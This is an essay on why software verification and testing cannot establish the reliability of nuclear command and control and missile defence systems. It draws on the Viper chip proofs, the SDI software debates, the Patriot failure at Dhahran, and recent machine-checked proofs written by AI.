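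Supporters of verification had conceded the basic point long before Smith or Borning wrote. The letter with the sorting program says that "we have no way of proving what users want", and gives the example of a verified program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody specified that it shouldn't. In the same issue Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, came close to Smith's idea of relative consistency. He argued that a formal specification is much like a program, so a verifier could show only that two encodings did the same thing. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, considered errors in specifications much more serious than bugs. He was not too worried about finding them, because in his experience users invariably noticed them very quickly. Users of a command and control system for nuclear war, however, would not have that chance to notice errors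 until the war started.

The Viper microprocessor is a real example of these problems. Researchers at Britain's defence ministry designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants, and kept it simple so that others could verify it. Avra Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) describes the proofs she carried out at Cambridge. The designers had described the chip at several levels. The top level specified how each instruction should change the memory and the visible registers. The next broke each instruction into a sequence of events, and the one below that described units such as the memory and the arithmetic unit.

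Cohn proved that the second level agreed with the top one. But both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover whether Viper could add correctly. At the third level she worked out what every instruction did, but for practical reasons did not finish comparing the results with the top level. Meanwhile, suppliers were selling Viper as a verified chip, and it was coming into use for releasing weapons from aircraft.

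The work did uncover minor errors in the top two descriptions. The chips did not appear to have them, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents, which also meant that the proofs were about something other than the design the factory had used. Cohn made a mistake when she turned a diagram of the third level into logic. She swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and found the mistake only later, by chance inspection. The top level also omitted resetting the chip and what it should do when memory failed to respond, so no proof against it could cover either. Cohn concluded that logical reasoning can apply to neither a device nor an intention. Her account is more telling than Fetzer's because she supported verification.

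A later study found the same pattern in software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the proved parts to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proofs depended on all of these being correct. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they examined only three systems and deliberately looked for mistakes where the proved parts met the rest of the system.

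### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now do much of the work that made verification so expensive. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant that gives less automatic help. Models have since become much stronger, and by late 2026 they were writing machine-checked proofs of new research mathematics. If the checker is sound, it matters little that a machine wrote these proofs or that people do not read them.

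People do have to read the statement that the machine has proved. Barwise warned in 1989 that errors often arise when someone translates an English description into a formal one. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a computer-checked proof for a question on a well-known list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but others soon pointed out that the formal statement was easier than the question Erdős and his co-authors had originally asked. A few weeks later, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring verification into everyday use, and that the difficulty would then be knowing whether the proved properties were the ones people cared about.

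Automation may make a careless specification more dangerous. A human programmer asked to factor 14 knows that 1 and 14 is a useless answer, even if the specification does not say so. Nothing in Smith's original specification would stop an automatic search from choosing the two-instruction program at the start of this section, which is also the easiest to prove correct. AI can also help by producing examples of what a specification allows, so that people can look for answers they do not want. This works well for factors, where a useless answer is obvious, but it would have helped with the moonrise of 1960 only if one of the examples had included the moon.

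## Why tests fall short of wartime conditions

People come to trust most programs through use, as users find mistakes that specifications and proofs missed and programmers correct them. Borning thought that nobody could be confident in a complex system until it had been tested for a period in actual use. Simulations and studies of possible failures expose some problems, but they cover only the circumstances that engineers anticipate. In his view, the worst failures come from circumstances and interactions that nobody anticipated.

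Even years of use may not expose a serious flaw. The designers of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, meant it to keep working if any one machine failed. It ran for several years before a single hardware fault brought down the whole network in October 1980.

### High alert and nuclear war

A nuclear command and control system runs all the time, so its staff soon find ordinary mistakes such as the one involving the moon. But it also has to work when both superpowers are on high alert. As far as Borning could tell from public sources, the US and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came closest, but it predated most of the computers he was writing about. A proper test would require many periods of great tension, which he considered unacceptably dangerous.

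An alert differs from a quiet day because each side watches and reacts to the other. If one side's bombers start their engines, the other side may raise its own alert, which the first side then detects. Borning therefore treated the two sets of forces as one interacting system. He cited an example from Paul Bracken's book on the command of nuclear forces. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, reports came in of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that these reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for an all-out strike on the Soviet Union. The jets were in fact a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet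 was on a scheduled exercise. A test planner might have anticipated any one of these events, but would have been very unlikely to anticipate all four on the same night.

A nuclear war would be even harder to rehearse. An explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable computers and power lines. After a test over the Pacific in 1962, streetlights failed in Hawaii, 800 miles away. A treaty ended such tests the following year, and engineers have since relied on simulators, calculations and underground explosions. Meanwhile, the military moved to integrated circuits, which are much more sensitive to the pulse.

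A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. New weapons lead to new specifications, which lead to new code. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of corrections to a program introduce another mistake. Engineers can rerun their old tests after a change, but those tests may not cover the new behaviour.

### What a simulation tests

Smith distrusted simulated wars for a more basic reason, which is that the people who write a simulation work from a model of the world, just as the programmers do. A simulation can therefore show that the program works under the model, but not that the model fits the world. If engineers had simulated the sky over Greenland before October 1960, they would probably have included missiles and meteors but left out the moon, as they did in the specification.

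According to GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, some defence projects tested against inaccurate models, and some left out tests of how the whole system worked together.

Simulations can still teach people something about the world if they include real equipment and real operators. In his 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Air Force captain Reginald Adams writes that the military's worldwide command network carried messages well enough in routine use, but its performance dropped sharply in an exercise that connected more regional centres. The exercise could reveal this problem even if no designer had foreseen it. But an exercise still leaves out the enemy, whose behaviour is the part of the model that engineers know least about.

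### How many tests it would take

The first launch of the space shuttle, in 1981, shows how easily tests can miss a fault. The shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. Programmers had corrected an earlier timing fault, and according to Borning their correction created a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on. They were out of step on the planned launch day, which delayed the launch.

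If a fault appears with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/67, the chance of seeing the fault is 14 per cent in ten starts, 63 per cent in 67 starts, and 95 per cent in 200 starts.

Engineers can start a computer 200 times, but they cannot arrange 200 nuclear crises. Suppose they want to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a command and control system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of crises. They would need 299 crises in a row without a failure, because a system that failed in exactly 1 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 298 of them. At one crisis every ten years, this would take about 3,000 years. A shorter run of successes rules out very little:

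| Crises without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Engineers face the same problem with civil aircraft, where the requirements are much stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy that just met this standard would run for more than a million years before it failed, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years for the first failure.

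The figure of 299 is optimistic because these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same and that the tests take place under actual operating conditions. Crises differ, and both sides change their forces and computers from one to the next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Since any correction may introduce a new fault, a cautious tester would restart the count after each one.

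Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian calculations, which combine the test results with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior opinion, n successes in n trials give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will succeed. They used this formula for methods of developing software, but it also applies to crises. After five crises without a failure, the chance that the system will work in the sixth is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. An observer could reach a much higher figure only by starting with strong confidence in the system, and would need good evidence for that confidence.

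Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a real command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

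Borning called SDI "the most extreme example so far of an untestable system". Its software, which he put at six to ten million lines, would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, leaving national leaders almost no time to decide anything. Engineers could test the parts and simulate the rest, but testing the whole system in battle would require a nuclear war.

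Parnas wrote in his resignation essays that no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions. He knew that engineers tested even minor changes to military aircraft software on the ground and then in flights that came close to battle conditions, and that mistakes still turned up in combat. Programmers corrected them in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. But a battle against ballistic missiles would be over before anyone could correct a program. The attacker could also change how its warheads and decoys behaved on the day of the attack, so even a good simulation would be out of date.

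The panel he left became known as the Eastport Study Group. In December 1985 it agreed that software was SDI's most serious problem, and proposed a decentralised system whose battle stations would not need tight coordination. One attraction of this design was that engineers could test a single station and infer how a large number of them would perform. The group also wanted simulators that could model the system and the threats to it. According to Adams, engineers would replace simulated parts with real ones as they became available, and in 1988 the Pentagon set up a National Test Bed for this kind of work.

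Borning answered that a station working mostly alone would have to do everything the whole system does, so it would be just as complex and hard to test. The stations would still affect one another. They would need to exchange data to track warheads and pick them out from decoys, and when one station destroyed a warhead, the resulting noise could confuse another's sensors. Only a realistic battle would show whether engineers had understood these effects.

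Stations that share a weakness may also fail together. Martin Moore worked through an example in *RISKS-1.10* (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985), an issue of the online forum on computer risks that Peter Neumann ran. In his example, an enemy finds a way to hide its missiles that fools one of 100 stations and has a 70 per cent chance of fooling each of the others. The chance that at least 30 stations respond correctly is then about one half, and the chance that at least 45 do is less than one in a thousand. Moore admitted that he had no idea how likely such shared failures were. Butler and Finelli later explained why tests would not establish how likely they were. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should almost never fail together if their failures are independent. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it.

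A false alarm could also activate SDI. General James Abrahamson, the programme's director, suggested putting important parts of it under automatic control only in a crisis. Borning objected that an accidental activation then could trigger alerts on both sides. He had opposed switching on launch-on-warning in a crisis for much the same reason.

### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that critics of SDI were passing off political opposition as computer science. That hardly describes Parnas, who had worked on military software for years. In *RISKS-1.10*, McCarthy argued that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task. If the physics allowed a good missile defence, he thought programmers could write and verify the software, though with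 difficulty. They would use computer-checked proofs, have many people review the critical parts, and concentrate on preventing the most serious kinds of mistake.

He went further in his unpublished drafts from that summer. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he pointed out that many programs already contain parts for handling emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. Programmers make those parts reliable by simulating conditions more demanding than they expect to meet. He added that nobody yet knew what SDI's software would have to do, so ten million instructions was as good or bad a guess as any other. He also argued that a defence could deter an attack without being perfect.

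McCarthy's main example was AT&T's electronic telephone switching program, which he described as about ten million instructions long. He wrote that it had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft dated ten days later, he gave the length as close to 50 million lines, so the comparison of sizes is loose.

The telephone network also had advantages that SDI would lack. AT&T introduced electronic switches over many years, and they carried ordinary calls every day, so engineers could learn from small failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention reports that the switches met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990, when switches on AT&T's long-distance network repeatedly knocked each other out of service. About half the calls failed for nine hours. The fault was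 in code, changed a month earlier, that told a switch what to do when a neighbouring switch recovered from a breakdown. McCarthy thought programmers could make this kind of emergency code reliable. The network's record shows that very large programs can work well, but it is poor evidence that they will work in new conditions.

He made a better argument in a 1987 letter to the *Stanford Daily*, where he wrote that if SDI's programs were well tested, the remaining bugs would be unlikely to show up in a single attack. Littlewood and Strigini cite some evidence for this from several large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. But those rates apply to the conditions in which they were measured, and a fault that almost never appears in peacetime could appear within minutes of an attack.

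McCarthy and Borning disagreed less than it seems. Borning doubted that anyone could know in advance that SDI's software would work, but he never claimed that reliable software for it was impossible. McCarthy wrote in *RISKS-1.10* that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps nobody could be sure of it. In the same issue, John Shore thought this uncertainty made it absurd to promise that the United States would dismantle its missiles once it had SDI.

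How much the uncertainty matters therefore depends on what the defence is for. Parnas judged SDI by President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, thought any progress towards a defence would be a major accomplishment. By 1990, according to Adams, the first phase was meant only to make Soviet planners less confident. An untested defence might achieve that, because the planners could not be sure it would fail.

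### When engineers can extrapolate

Henry Spencer, of the University of Toronto, thought critics of SDI were asking for something engineers never have. In *Re: Predicting system reliability* (1991), a message to the same forum, he pointed out that no airliner goes through the worst conceivable turbulence before it enters service, and no building goes through a once-in-a-century wind. Nobody had tested the existing nuclear forces under nuclear attack either, though people credited them with keeping the peace for 40 years. Engineers routinely use milder tests to predict how a system will perform in the worst case. He thought the useful question was how to do this well, and that a demand to test the worst case was often a disguised call to cancel the project.

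Parnas had explained six years earlier why this works better for buildings than for programs. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so engineers can describe the beam with continuous functions. If they know its normal operating range and keep it within that range, it will behave as they expect. A program has a huge number of separate states, and a small change in the input can send it down a different path. For example, it might handle 999 warheads correctly and fail at 1,000 because a programmer left room for only three digits.

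Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about safety margins. A bridge that can carry twice its expected load is probably safe under the expected load, because bridges fail from too much load. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, so testers may have no single quantity they can increase to make a test harsher.

One of Spencer's own examples supports them. A chip manufacturer's computers became extremely busy late each evening, when the night's simulations started, and the heavy load exposed a fault in the operating system. An interruption could cause a failure only if it arrived within a gap of about a hundred nanoseconds. The software was already in wide use and had run well under lighter loads, with no sign of the problem. Stress tests are worth running because they can expose such faults, even if passing one proves little.

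Extrapolation is reasonable when engineers know which quantity causes the trouble and have seen the system respond to it gradually. This is sometimes true of software, but much less likely to be true of a whole command and control system in a nuclear war, where engineers would be extrapolating to new enemy tactics, damaged equipment and frightened operators all at once.

### Dhahran and Golden Dome

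Six days after Spencer's message, on 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software problem that made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Patriot had never defended against a Scud before the war, and nobody had expected it to run continuously for so long.

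The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by a stored value for one tenth. That value was too small by about one part in a million. Over 100 hours the error added up to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

The failure supports Borning's warning that designers test for the circumstances they anticipate, but it does not show that the system was untestable. Testers could have run a battery for 100 hours. Because the error grew steadily, they could also have predicted it from a measurement after eight hours, using Spencer's kind of extrapolation.

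Engineers found the fault during the war. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that corrected software reached Saudi Arabia the day before the attack but did not reach the battery until afterwards. Patriot's engineers had weeks of fighting in which to notice the problem and write a correction, while SDI's engineers would have had about half an hour.

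The United States is now planning another defence of this kind. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space to hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 he said it would be fully operational before his term ended in January 2029. Engineers can fire interceptors at target missiles repeatedly until they know how well a single interceptor performs, but they cannot stage a large attack by an enemy that has kept its decoys secret.
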